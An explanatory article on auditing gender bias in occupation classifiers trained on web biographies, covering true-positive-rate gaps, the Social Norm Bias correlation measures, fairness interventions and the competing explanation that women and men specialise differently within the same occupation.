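# Robustness checks for gender bias in text classifiers: testing a gender-norm effect by deleting words and resampling

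## How gender bias is measured in a classifier that guesses occupations

An occupation classifier predicts what a person does for a living from the text of a short biography. Recruiters can use one because many people's websites never state a job title in a form that a database can read. Since 2019, researchers have also used the task to study gender bias in text classifiers. They know the correct occupation for every biography and can usually tell the person's gender from the pronouns, so they can check whether a model performs equally well for women and men. A difference is fairly easy to find but much harder to explain, because the words people use about themselves reflect both their gender and their work.

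*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) explains the task with an invented biography that opens "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The rest mentions an honours degree from Lehigh University and years of work in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The classifier receives everything except the opening sentence and has to predict "nurse". An auditor wants to know which words the prediction depends on. "Diabetes" and "patient support" are reasonable evidence. "She" and "Nancy" are also evidence statistically, because most nurses in the data are women, but a model that relies on them will more often misclassify a male nurse with exactly the same career.

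### The biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues took their data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with what looked like a name, followed by "is a" and an occupation title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and dropped duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies in English. The occupations vary widely in size, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. The median biography has 72 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), so the classifier typically has only a paragraph to work with.

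The opening sentence of each biography states the person's occupation, so the researchers withhold it from the model. They determine each person's gender from the pronouns. People often write their own biographies in the third person, so "she" or "he" is probably the subject's own choice, though nobody can confirm who wrote any particular biography. The researchers acknowledge that coding gender in two categories leaves some people out.

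The training set contains 65% of the biographies, the validation set (used to check a model during development) contains 10%, and the test set contains 25%, with the same mix of occupations in each. The bias figures come from the test set, which has 99,335 biographies.

### From text to a score

The simplest way to turn a biography into numbers is to count words. Each word in the vocabulary gets a position in a list, and the entry there records how often the word occurs in the biography or, as in the 2019 study, only whether it occurs. This method discards word order and any similarity between words, so "hospital" is as unrelated to "clinic" as it is to "guitar".

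Word embeddings address the second problem. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the words in each biography to get one fairly short list per person.

Averaging still ignores order and context. BERT, a neural language model from 2018, computes a representation of each word that depends on the words around it. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, trained BERT further on the biographies and compared it with the two simpler methods. (The 2019 study had used an older kind of neural network, a recurrent one, in that role.)

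For the word counts and the averaged embeddings, both studies used logistic regression, with a separate yes-or-no model for each of the 28 occupations. The surgeon model multiplies each feature $x_j$ of a biography by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

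A positive weight raises the surgeon score and a negative weight lowers it. When the features are word counts, each weight belongs to one word, so an auditor can look up the weight for "she". Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) did this in *What's in a Name?* with a closely related model that had access to names and pronouns. For "surgeon", the words "she" and "her" had large negative weights and "he" had a positive one.

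With averaged embeddings, the features are no longer words, but Cheng and colleagues get something similar to a word's weight by measuring how closely the word's embedding aligns with the model's weight vector. BERT has no equivalent, because a word's contribution changes from sentence to sentence. Even when the features are words, a weight describes one word with all the others held fixed, so it can mislead when several words tend to occur together.

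Newer language models can guess occupations from a prompt, with no training on the biographies. In October 2026, Kher, Do and colleagues gave 16 small open models 30,000 of the test biographies and the list of 28 occupations to choose from (*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*). Accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 74.6% across the models.

### The gap between women and men

The standard measure of bias starts from the true positive rate. For women surgeons, this is the share whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. The gender gap for an occupation $c$ is the women's rate minus the men's:

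$$\text{Gap}_c = \text{TPR}_{\text{women},c} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},c}$$

A negative gap means that the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men. The measure compares how often the classifier recognises women and men who have the same job, so it doesn't penalise a classifier for the fact that few surgeons are women.

In the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, women make up 14.6% of surgeons. The word-based classifier, with names and pronouns left in, recognised 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. At these rates, in a group of 10,000 surgeons with 1,460 women and 8,540 men, the classifier would recognise about 796 of the women and 6,063 of the men. Women would then make up 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised (796 of 6,859). A recruiter who contacted only those surgeons would have a pool with a smaller share of women than the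 profession has.

Among correct predictions, the ratio of women to men equals the original ratio times the women's true positive rate divided by the men's, here 54.5/71, or about 0.77. If the classifier recognises the minority group in an occupation less often, that group's share of the correct predictions is therefore even smaller than its original share. This was the usual pattern in 2019. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the share of women and the gap in true positive rates was 0.85 for the word-based classifier, 0.86 for averaged embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network. Removing names and pronouns reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them.

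### One number for 28 gaps

To make models easier to compare, Romanov and colleagues combine the 28 gaps into one number, the root mean square. They square each gap, average the squares over the set of occupations $C$, and take the square root. Squaring prevents gaps of opposite sign from cancelling, whereas in a plain average a gap of +0.10 for nurses and one of −0.10 for surgeons would cancel to zero.

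$$\text{Gap}^{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \text{Gap}_c^2}$$

Squaring also gives large gaps more influence, which they wanted. For four occupations with gaps of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.40, the ordinary average is 0.115 and the root mean square is 0.20. On the real biographies, with names and pronouns included, their baseline model had a root mean square gap of 0.173 and a largest single gap of 0.511. The root mean square doesn't show which occupations are responsible or which gender is disadvantaged in each, so it is best read alongside the individual gaps.

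A measure that squares the gaps also tends to come out too high. Each measured gap is the true gap plus sampling noise, and squaring prevents positive and negative noise from cancelling out. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed this for the variance of a model's performance across groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups. In one of their simulated settings, 5,000 people are split into 100 groups of 50, and the model's true accuracy is 80% for every group. The true variance is therefore zero, but the expected measured variance is 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points.

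They did not study the root mean square gap, but the same algebra applies to it. The problem is worst for small occupations. The test data contain about 350 rappers. If 35 of them were women and the true rate for women were 60%, the measured rate would typically be off by about 8 percentage points by chance alone.

Researchers still use the gap in true positive rate, but they calculate it in different ways, which makes published figures hard to compare. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used it to track a small language model repeatedly trained on its own output. They subtract the women's rate from the men's, the reverse of the 2019 convention, and describe their summary as an average of squared gaps, with no square root. This summary figure rose from 13.18 to 19.38 in one series of five training rounds. Their model also had an easier task, because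 it chose between only the correct occupation and one related alternative, such as nurse or physician.

Kher and colleagues instead measure how much the overall mix of occupations predicted for women differs from the mix predicted for men. A perfect classifier would have a large gap, because women and men in the data hold different jobs. Of their 16 models, the one with the smallest gap, 13.3%, classified only 28.7% of the biographies correctly. The true positive rate is the better starting point for testing whether a classifier treats women and men in the same job alike.

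### Differences among women in the same job

The gap compares women as a group with men as a group, so it cannot show whether a classifier favours some women over others. To test whether women in a male-dominated occupation get higher occupation scores when their biographies read more like men's, Cheng and colleagues built a second model, the norm scorer, which estimates from the wording how likely a biography is to use "she". They then checked whether its output rises or falls with the occupation score.

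For that they used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only their order. Here are five made-up women surgeons:

| Surgeon | Norm score (higher = closer to "she" biographies) | Rank | Surgeon score | Rank | Squared difference in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 0.35 | 2 | 0.90 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
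| D | 0.60 | 4 | 0.55 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.90 | 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 38. With $n$ people and no ties, the formula is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \times \text{sum of squared differences}}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 38}{5 \times 24} = -0.9$$

A Spearman correlation of 1 means that the two orders match exactly, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that they are barely related. Here the women whose biographies read least like typical "she" biographies mostly get the highest surgeon scores. Raising A's surgeon score from 0.95 to 0.99 would not change the Spearman correlation, because the order stays the same. It would change the more familiar Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Cheng and colleagues chose Spearman because they cared about any steady rise or fall, straight or curved. It also suits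 classifier scores, which often bunch up near 0 and 1.

Five people are too few to prove much. Their surgeon scores can fall in 120 different orders, and 10 of those give a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction, so chance alone would produce a result this strong about 8% of the time. Counting how often shuffled data give a result at least as strong as the real one is called a permutation test.

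Resampling means reusing the data at hand to judge how far a result depends on luck. One form, the bootstrap, draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. The result is recomputed for many such samples to see how much it varies. The bootstrap doesn't correct a measure that is already skewed. When Lum and colleagues simulated groups with identical true performance, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups excluded the true value, zero, in all 1,000 runs.

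### What an association could mean

If an auditor finds a clearly negative correlation among many real women surgeons, the classifier may be using proxies, which are features that carry information about gender without stating it. "Husband" and "mother" are plain examples. Romanov and colleagues give a subtler example, a mention of softball, which is no good reason to think someone less likely to be a software engineer. The auditor can check for proxies by word deletion, also called ablation, which means removing chosen words from the model's input and measuring the association again.

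Choosing the words is difficult because many of them may reflect the job as well as the person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues offered two explanations for the differences that remain between women's and men's biographies after names and pronouns are removed. Women and men may present themselves differently, or they may specialise in different parts of the same occupation. If women surgeons more often work in specialties that are rare in the training data, a classifier could give them lower scores without any preference for a masculine style. In a small occupation, a modest correlation might be due to chance. The norm score is also a model's estimate and could reflect something other than gendered language. A correlation between gendered language and a classifier's score could therefore come from gender norms, the content of the job, chance or a faulty measure.

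## The case that classifiers reward conformity to gender norms

Cheng and colleagues argue for the gender-norm explanation. They claim that an occupation classifier gives higher scores to people whose biographies fit the norms of the gender that dominates the occupation, an effect they call Social Norm Bias. A woman surgeon would score higher if her biography read more like a man's, and a woman nurse if hers read more like a typical woman's. They also claim that common methods for making classifiers fair often leave this bias in place, because they compare women as a group with men as a group and ignore differences among women.

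Social Norm Bias is an association between a classifier's predictions and how closely people follow social norms. A correlation meets this definition whatever its cause. The claim that classifiers reward conformity is stronger because it requires the gendered language itself to change the score.

### Building the norm scorer

Pronouns show whether a biography is about a woman, but the data contain no label for how closely it follows gender norms. People's ratings of individual words would be hard to use instead, because the available lists cover only a few hundred words, while the biographies contain tens of thousands, and there is no obvious way to combine word ratings into a rating for a whole biography.

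Cheng and colleagues instead trained a logistic regression on averaged word embeddings to predict whether each biography used "she" or "he". They first removed the pronouns and titles, so the model had to rely on other differences between the two groups. The norm score reflects more than stereotypes: a mention of a women's college raises it because most people who attended one use "she".

Such a model would partly learn to recognise occupations if it were trained on the raw data. Suppose the data contain biographies of 150 women surgeons and 850 men surgeons, and all of them use the word "surgery". The model would learn to associate "surgery" with men, because 85% of these biographies are men's. Women who wrote more about surgery would then get lower norm scores and higher surgeon scores, and this negative correlation would have nothing to do with gender norms.

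To prevent this, the researchers weighted the biographies so that women and men count equally within each occupation. If an occupation has $S$ women and $H$ men, the weights are

$$\text{weight of a woman} = \frac{H}{\max(S,H)}, \qquad \text{weight of a man} = \frac{S}{\max(S,H)}$$

Each woman surgeon in the example gets a weight of 850/850 = 1, and each man gets 150/850, or about 0.176. The women's weights add up to 150, and so do the men's. "Surgery" now appears equally often on both sides and is no help in guessing gender. (The weighting also means that a very unbalanced occupation has less influence on the norm scorer. These 1,000 surgeons have a total weight of 300, while 1,000 people in an evenly split occupation would have a total weight of 1,000.)

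The weighting removes the effect of the occupation as a whole but not of topics within it. If women surgeons wrote more about breast surgery and men wrote more about knees, the model could still use those words. Cheng and colleagues cite the word "computer", which their norm scorer treats as slightly masculine even though it is good evidence that someone is a software engineer. So they also trained scorers without task-relevant words as a separate check.

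### Comparing the scorer with human judgement

The norm scorer predicted the pronoun correctly for 68% of biographies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on evenly balanced data. Some errors are unavoidable, and they are even useful here, because a scorer that was always right and always certain would give every woman a score near 1, leaving almost no differences among women to study. However, the modest accuracy makes the score a rough estimate for any one person.

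Newer models don't necessarily do better on real text. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), models, including large language models, predicted the gender of applicants to a medical residency programme with 63% accuracy after the researchers neutralised names and pronouns.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that the scorer has learned gender norms, so Cheng and colleagues compared it with human ratings. Jarret Crawford and colleagues had published a list of 600 words in 2004, with ratings by students at US universities from 1 (most feminine) to 5 (most masculine). Words such as "wife", "husband", "princess" and "prince" had the most extreme ratings. For each word $w$ on the list, Cheng and colleagues calculated a weight in the norm scorer, using the word's embedding $e_w$ and the scorer's vector of coefficients $W$:

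$$\beta_w = \frac{e_w \cdot W}{|e_w|\,|W|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is near 1 or −1 when the word points strongly towards one gender and near 0 when it points to neither. The rank correlation between these weights and the human ratings was 0.68. (That this equals the accuracy is a coincidence.)

This is good evidence that the scorer classifies words by gender much as other people do, but weaker evidence about biographies. Some of the 600 words name family roles or titles that almost anyone would classify correctly, and many biographies contain few such words. The comparison also takes words one at a time, so it can't show that people would rank whole biographies in the same order as the scorer.

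### From one occupation to 28

The within-occupation correlation, $r_c$, is the rank correlation from the surgeon example, calculated for all the women in occupation $c$. If $G(x)$ is the norm score of biography $x$, $Y_c(x)$ is its score for the occupation, and $S_c$ is the set of women in the occupation, then

$$r_c = \text{Spearman}\big(G(x),\, Y_c(x)\big) \quad \text{over all } x \in S_c$$

A negative value again means that more masculine biographies tend to get higher scores. The calculation includes only women, so the average difference between women and men can't produce a negative value.

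Any single $r_c$ could have a local explanation, such as an unusual specialty. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern across occupations. If classifiers favour the norms of the majority gender, $r_c$ should be negative where men dominate and positive where women do. The cross-occupation correlation, ρ, measures this by comparing $r_c$ with the share of women, $p_c$:

$$\rho = \text{Spearman}(p_c,\, r_c) \quad \text{over the 28 occupations}$$

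Suppose women make up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the people in five made-up occupations, and the $r_c$ values are −0.30, −0.10, 0, 0.10 and 0.30. The two lists have the same order, so ρ is 1. If every $r_c$ were ten times smaller, from −0.03 to 0.03, ρ would still be 1. A high ρ therefore shows a consistent pattern across occupations, but it doesn't show that the effect is large in any of them. It also doesn't show that $r_c$ changes sign, since five positive values in increasing order would also give a ρ of 1.

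The individual correlations therefore also matter. Among 10,677 women professors, $r_c$ was about 0.10 for the classifier based on word counts and −0.02 for the one based on averaged embeddings. Both are very weak. In the researchers' plots, $r_c$ is more negative in occupations with more men and more positive in those with more women, as the theory predicts.

### How a word like "husband" could acquire a weight

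A classifier can behave this way without any concept of gender norms. Suppose 5% of women mention a husband in their biographies, whatever their job, and no men do. If 15% of surgeons are women, 0.75% of surgeons' biographies contain the word "husband". If women make up half of everyone else, 2.5% of the other biographies contain it. The word is less than a third as common among surgeons, so a classifier learns to treat it as evidence against being a surgeon, even though women surgeons mention their husbands as often as other women do.

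In a model with no other gendered words, the weight for "husband" would be about −1.2. Mentioning her husband would lower a woman surgeon's score from 0.80 to about 0.54. The word also raises her norm score, which pushes $r_c$ for surgeons below zero. By the same calculation, if 90% of nurses were women, 4.5% of nurses' biographies would mention a husband, and the word would raise the nurse score.

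Removing pronouns can make this more likely. When the text includes "she", the pronoun already indicates the person's gender, and in this example "husband" would add no further information about it. Without "she", "husband" becomes useful as a proxy for gender.

The real classifiers give weight to such words. Cheng and colleagues examined the six occupations with the most unequal numbers of women and men: surgeon, software engineer, composer, nurse, dietitian and yoga teacher. They compared a word-count classifier trained on everyone with classifiers trained separately on women and men, looking for words with large weights in both the occupation classifier and the norm scorer. For the classifier trained on everyone, they found "miss", "mom", "wife", "mother" and "husband". For the separate classifiers, they found "girls", "women", "romance" and "daughter", among others. "Mother" was on both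 lists because the selection rule allowed a word to qualify even if its weight was somewhat larger in the other model.

### Results

The researchers tested five ways of making the occupation classifiers fairer:

- **Reweighting** gives women and men equal total weight within each occupation, using the same formula as the norm scorer.
- **Separate thresholds** leave the trained model alone but change the score that a woman or a man needs to count as, say, a surgeon.
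- **Separate classifiers** means training one model on women and another on men.
- **The name penalty**, which Romanov and colleagues had introduced in 2019, discourages the model during training from being right more often for people with some kinds of names than others.
- **Reductions** turn the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some errors cost more than others. The researchers used this only with averaged embeddings. It was too slow for BERT, and with word counts it reduced neither the gender gap nor ρ.

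| Text representation | Intervention | Accuracy | Gender gap (root mean square) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Reweighting | 0.92 | 0.078 | 0.79 |
| Word counts | Separate thresholds | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Word counts | Separate classifiers | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Word counts | Name penalty | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | Reweighting | 0.94 | 0.061 | 0.77 |
| Averaged embeddings | Separate thresholds | 0.97 | 0 | 0.85 |
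| Averaged embeddings | Separate classifiers | 0.94 | 0.060 | 0.82 |
| Averaged embeddings | Reductions | 0.88 | 0.035 | 0.59 |
| BERT | Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| BERT | Separate thresholds | 0.85 | 0 | 0.46 |
| BERT | Separate classifiers | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

(The accuracy for BERT is for choosing among all 28 occupations. The other accuracies are averages over 28 yes-or-no questions, which are much easier, so they aren't comparable with BERT's.)

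A later version of the paper added two models with adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained alongside an opposing model that predicts people's gender from the classifier's output. This brought the total to 13 pairs of model and intervention, with ρ ranging from 0.41 to 0.85. The researchers marked all 13 as statistically significant. With 28 occupations, any ρ above about 0.37 is significant at the usual 5% level.

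The 13 rows are impressively consistent, but they are not independent confirmations because they all use the same biographies and norm scorer. A flaw in either would affect every row. The highest values come from classifiers that use averaged embeddings, as the norm scorer does, so some of the agreement may come from the shared representation.

### Why separate thresholds leave ρ unchanged

With separate thresholds, the gender gap is exactly zero for all three text representations, yet ρ is as high as with no intervention. The earlier example of five invented women surgeons shows why. Their surgeon scores were 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.10, and the correlation with their norm scores was −0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier recognises three of the five, or 60%. If it recognises 80% of the men, the gap is −20 percentage points.

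Lowering the women's threshold to 0.35 closes the gap, because the classifier now also recognises the woman who scored 0.40. But the scores and their order are unchanged, so the correlation is still −0.9. The woman who remains unrecognised has the biography that reads most like a typical woman's.

This follows from the definition of a rank correlation and holds for any method that changes the thresholds but keeps the order within each group. The experiment shows that there was a strong pattern to preserve. The rows with separate thresholds are a convenient baseline, since their ρ is the same as for the unmodified classifier.

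Adversarial training had the opposite result, lowering ρ but leaving the gender gap high. An auditor who checks only one of the two measures can therefore miss a problem that shows up in the other.

### Changing the training

Most of the other interventions changed ρ little from that baseline. Reweighting lowered it from 0.80 to 0.79 for word counts and from 0.85 to 0.77 for averaged embeddings, and left it at 0.46 for BERT. Reductions lowered ρ more, from 0.85 to 0.59, but accuracy also fell, from 0.97 to 0.88. With BERT, separate classifiers gave a slightly higher ρ than the baseline, an exception to the researchers' general statement that methods using separate thresholds have the highest values.

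The small effect of reweighting is some evidence against the "husband" explanation. Once women have half the weight in every occupation, the word is equally common among surgeons and everyone else in the example above (2.5% in both), so it no longer helps the classifier identify surgeons. Separate classifiers should also remove the mechanism, because a model trained only on women can't use "husband" to tell women from men. It will treat the word as evidence against being a surgeon only if women surgeons mention their husbands less often than other women do.

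For surgeons, Cheng and colleagues found that gendered words generally had less weight in the separate classifiers. But ρ fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 for averaged embeddings and from 0.80 to 0.78 for word counts, so the gender imbalance in the training data probably explains only a small part of the pattern. The rest must involve differences between women in different occupations. Women in male-dominated jobs may write in a less typically feminine way than other women, or the content of their work may overlap with what the norm scorer has learned to call masculine. Either would count as Social Norm Bias under the researchers' definition, but the second is a much weaker reason to say that a classifier rewards conformity.

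The researchers' wording became somewhat more cautious. The abstract of an early version, *SNoB*, refers to "masculine and feminine gender norms". The 2023 version in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* refers to "inferred gender norms" and calls the bias "frequently" residual, meaning that it often remains after an intervention. "Inferred" is the better description because the norms are whatever the scorer learned from English-language web pages. As the researchers acknowledge, no norm scorer is unique, and another reasonable one might rank the same women differently.

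### Why the researchers call it a harm

They start from the moral view that gender shouldn't hinder anyone's career, including how people express their gender as well as which pronouns they use. A classifier used in recruiting should therefore be equally likely to recognise two equally qualified women surgeons, however feminine their biographies are.

They distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a classifier makes real members of an occupation invisible, for example by failing to recognise some women as surgeons. Allocational harm occurs when people receive fewer opportunities as a result. Both would repeat patterns that social scientists have found among human employers. Madeline Heilman, for instance, describes how people see a poor fit between stereotypes of women and jobs they associate with men, which holds back women's careers. Other research found that women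 in science and engineering present themselves in particular ways to win their colleagues' respect. A classifier that favoured masculine biographies would add to the pressure to do so.

The argument about thresholds makes this more worrying in practice, because adjusting a model's output after training is easy and companies already do it. Cheng and colleagues cite LinkedIn, which developed a way to rerank candidates so that the results recruiters see reflect the mix of people in the wider pool. The service affected more than 600 million users. The researchers did not test LinkedIn's ranking. If its underlying scores favoured masculine biographies, though, a recruiter could see a fair number of women but mainly those who fit the norm, and a good result on the gender gap would help to hide the problem.

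The study does not estimate how many people this would affect. Because $r_c$ and ρ depend only on order, neither measures how many women a classifier misses because of their wording. In *Algorithms for Hiring*, Blumberg reports De-Arteaga's view that companies could use the measures when choosing between algorithms, and that similar biases probably exist in areas such as health care and lending. De-Arteaga adds that more work is needed to establish how widespread the bias is in those areas and what its consequences are.

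### Newer models

No study appears to have recalculated $r_c$ or ρ for the large language models that have since replaced BERT. The closest test uses the same biographies but changes the names. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) took 270 biographies from each of the 28 occupations, half of them about women, and inserted each of 470 first names into every biography. They then asked four small open language models to predict the occupation, using more than 3.5 million prompts per model.

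For each name, the researchers compared the true positive rate in an occupation with the share of people with that name who are female. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. Women make up 24% of the pastors and 93% of the dietitians in the data. The model was better at recognising pastors with masculine names and dietitians with feminine ones. One biography described a nutrition practice and the writer's pregnancy and becoming a mother. The model classified the writer as a dietitian when the name was Bonnie and as a personal trainer when it was Hunter.

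This is in one respect stronger evidence than a correlation among real women, because the rest of the biography stays the same and differences in people's work can't explain the result. The experiment also shows that a language model can favour the majority gender in an occupation without being trained on these biographies. But a first name is an explicit sign of gender, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models respond to a feminine way of writing.

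Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, came closer to that question by testing 18 language models on résumés without names. They took 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added hobbies, activities, volunteering and languages associated with different genders and ethnic groups, such as building custom PCs or baking pastries. The models they tested on inferring gender did so very reliably, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) between 0.91 and 0.98. Overall, the hiring judgements favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, although differences between women and men within an ethnic group were smaller than those between ethnic groups.

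Such clear markers are much easier to detect than the ordinary differences between women's and men's biographies, so the result may overstate what happens with real applicants. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested gendered wording itself, but measured how models write in reply rather than whom they select. None of these three studies ranks real women in the same job by how typically feminine their writing is, so they leave open whether current models show the pattern that Cheng and colleagues found.

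## The case that something else explains the association

Norm scores and occupation scores can be associated even if a classifier gives gendered language no weight. Specialisation within occupations, which De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested as a cause of the gaps they found, would be enough to produce the association. Cheng and colleagues assume that a fair occupation classifier should show no association with gender norms. But if the norm score partly measures the kind of work people do, a classifier could fail that standard without responding to gender norms.

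### Two kinds of surgeon

Suppose that 1,000 surgeons, 850 men and 150 women, work in either orthopaedic surgery or breast surgery. If 80% of the men and half of the women are orthopaedic surgeons, there are 755 orthopaedic surgeons (680 men and 75 women) and 245 breast surgeons (170 men and 75 women). The classifier uses only words about the work and gives no weight to words like "husband" or "mother".

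The training data contain about three times as many orthopaedic surgeons as breast surgeons. If "knee" and "breast" are equally rare in other occupations, "knee" raises the odds that someone is a surgeon about three times as much as "breast" does. A woman whose orthopaedic biography scores 0.90 would get about 0.74 for an otherwise identical biography about breast surgery.

The norm scorer gives women and men equal total weight within the occupation. Half of the women and 20% of the men do breast surgery, so after weighting, women make up about 71% of breast surgeons (50/70) and 38% of orthopaedic surgeons (50/130). Words about breast surgery therefore raise the norm score. Individual scores also vary for other reasons, so eight of the women might look like this:

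| Surgeon | Specialty | Norm score | Rank | Surgeon score | Rank | Squared difference in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Orthopaedic | 0.33 | 1 | 0.89 | 6 | 25 |
| B | Orthopaedic | 0.36 | 2 | 0.93 | 8 | 36 |
| C | Orthopaedic | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 | 5 | 4 |
| D | Orthopaedic | 0.43 | 4 | 0.91 | 7 | 9 |
| E | Breast | 0.67 | 5 | 0.73 | 2 | 9 |
| F | Breast | 0.70 | 6 | 0.77 | 4 | 4 |
| G | Breast | 0.73 | 7 | 0.71 | 1 | 36 |
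| H | Breast | 0.76 | 8 | 0.75 | 3 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 148, so

$$r_c = 1 - \frac{6 \times 148}{8 \times 63} = -0.76$$

Within each specialty, however, the correlation is exactly zero. The classifier favours orthopaedic surgeons, but an auditor who saw only the overall correlation of −0.76 would conclude that it favours women who write like men.

Real specialties overlap much more than this. If the two scores are unrelated within each specialty, the overall rank correlation is the correlation of specialty with the norm score multiplied by the correlation of specialty with the surgeon score. In the table, these two correlations are 0.87 and −0.87. If they were 0.4 and −0.4, $r_c$ would be −0.16, still larger in size than the 0.10 that Cheng and colleagues found for professors.

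The same mechanism would produce the pattern across occupations. If the example were about nursing, with women and men swapped, the more common specialty would be the one women choose more often. Its words would raise both the norm score and the nurse score, so $r_c$ would be positive. ρ would be high if, in many occupations, the most common kind of work were also the kind that the majority gender does more often.

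The classifier would still be harmful if this explanation is right, because a recruiter who relied on it would miss more breast surgeons than orthopaedic surgeons, though both are equally surgeons. The remedy would be to train it on more biographies of breast surgeons, since deleting "husband" would not help.

### What résumés show about specialisation

Differences of this kind exist in real occupations. In *The Resume Paradox*, Minot, Maier and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 200 million US résumés, using estimates of each worker's gender. Among software developers, "requirements", "cases" and "tests" were more common in women's résumés, while "embedded" and "hardware" were more common in men's. The researchers link this to the larger share of women in quality assurance and of men in hardware work. Among lawyers, women used more family law terms, such as "domestic" and "guardianship",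 while men used more terms from intellectual property and personal injury law.

The lawyers also show why a list of gendered words can't establish what explains the association. On a family lawyer's résumé, "family", "child" and "divorce" describe the job, but they also look like words about someone's private life, and a norm scorer could easily learn to treat them as feminine.

Another of the study's results resembles the example of the two kinds of surgeon. Minot and colleagues used a language model to compare what workers wrote about their jobs with official US job descriptions, and ranked the possible job titles by similarity. On average, the correct title ranked higher for men in computing and mathematical jobs and higher for women in office and administrative jobs. Perhaps the work of the majority gender in each job is closer to the official description. But the language model had learned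 from books, news stories and Reddit comments, so it could also have picked up gender associations there.

Large differences in wording need not go with worse treatment. Minot and colleagues expected women's pay to be furthest behind men's in occupations where the two groups' résumés differed most. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups use every word equally often and grows as their vocabularies move apart. (Between whole occupations, it ranged from 0.037 for real estate appraisers and brokers to 0.498 for dishwashers and aerospace engineers.)

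They found the opposite. In data from 2005 to 2017, the correlation between this divergence and women's pay as a share of men's was 0.34, or 11% of the variation. With controls for other differences between occupations, the average woman earned about $2,797 more a year for each doubling of the divergence. The result also held when the researchers controlled for how strongly the words were linked to one gender. They suggest that specialisation may be part of the reason, perhaps because women need more experience and skills to overcome the pay gap.

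The study compares occupations, so it can't show that any individual woman would earn more by writing differently, and it didn't test a classifier. But it weakens the inference from "women in this job write differently from men" to "women in this job are worse off".

### Controlling for too little and for too much

An auditor could respond by comparing only women who do the same kind of work, but it is hard to decide what to hold fixed. In *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two ways to get this wrong.

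Omitted-variable bias occurs when an analysis leaves out a factor that matters. Leaving out the surgeons' specialty turned a correlation of zero into −0.76. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a famous real case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments. It had appeared in the overall figures because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

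Controlling for too little can make a classifier look discriminatory when it isn't, but controlling for too much can also hide real discrimination. The second problem, called included-variable bias, occurs when an analysis controls for something that differs between the groups but has no legitimate bearing on the decision. Suppose a classifier lowers the surgeon scores of women who mention a husband. If the auditor compares these women only with each other, the penalty disappears from the results because all of them have received it.

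Jung and colleagues propose a method called risk-adjusted regression, which replaces a long list of controls with a single number for how strong the legitimate reason for a decision was. They applied it to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. After stopping someone, an officer could frisk the person for weapons. The legitimate reason for a frisk is the risk that the person is carrying one, and the records show what officers found. The method has three steps:

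1. **Estimate the risk.** The researchers took the people whom officers had frisked in the first two years and trained a model to predict who had a weapon, using everything on record from before the frisk. They then used the model to estimate the risk for everyone whom police stopped in the next two years, whether or not a frisk followed.
2. **Compare people at equal risk.** They fitted a regression that predicts a frisk from only the person's racial group and estimated risk:

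$$\log\frac{P(\text{frisk})}{1-P(\text{frisk})} = a_{\text{group}} + b \cdot \log\frac{\text{risk}}{1-\text{risk}}$$

The difference between two groups' values of $a$ shows how much the odds of a frisk differ for people with the same risk. A difference of 0.69, for example, means that the odds are twice as high.

3. **Allow for missing information.** Officers may have noticed things that they did not write down. The researchers imagined a hidden factor that could as much as triple the odds both of a frisk and of finding a weapon, and calculated how far it could move the result in either direction.

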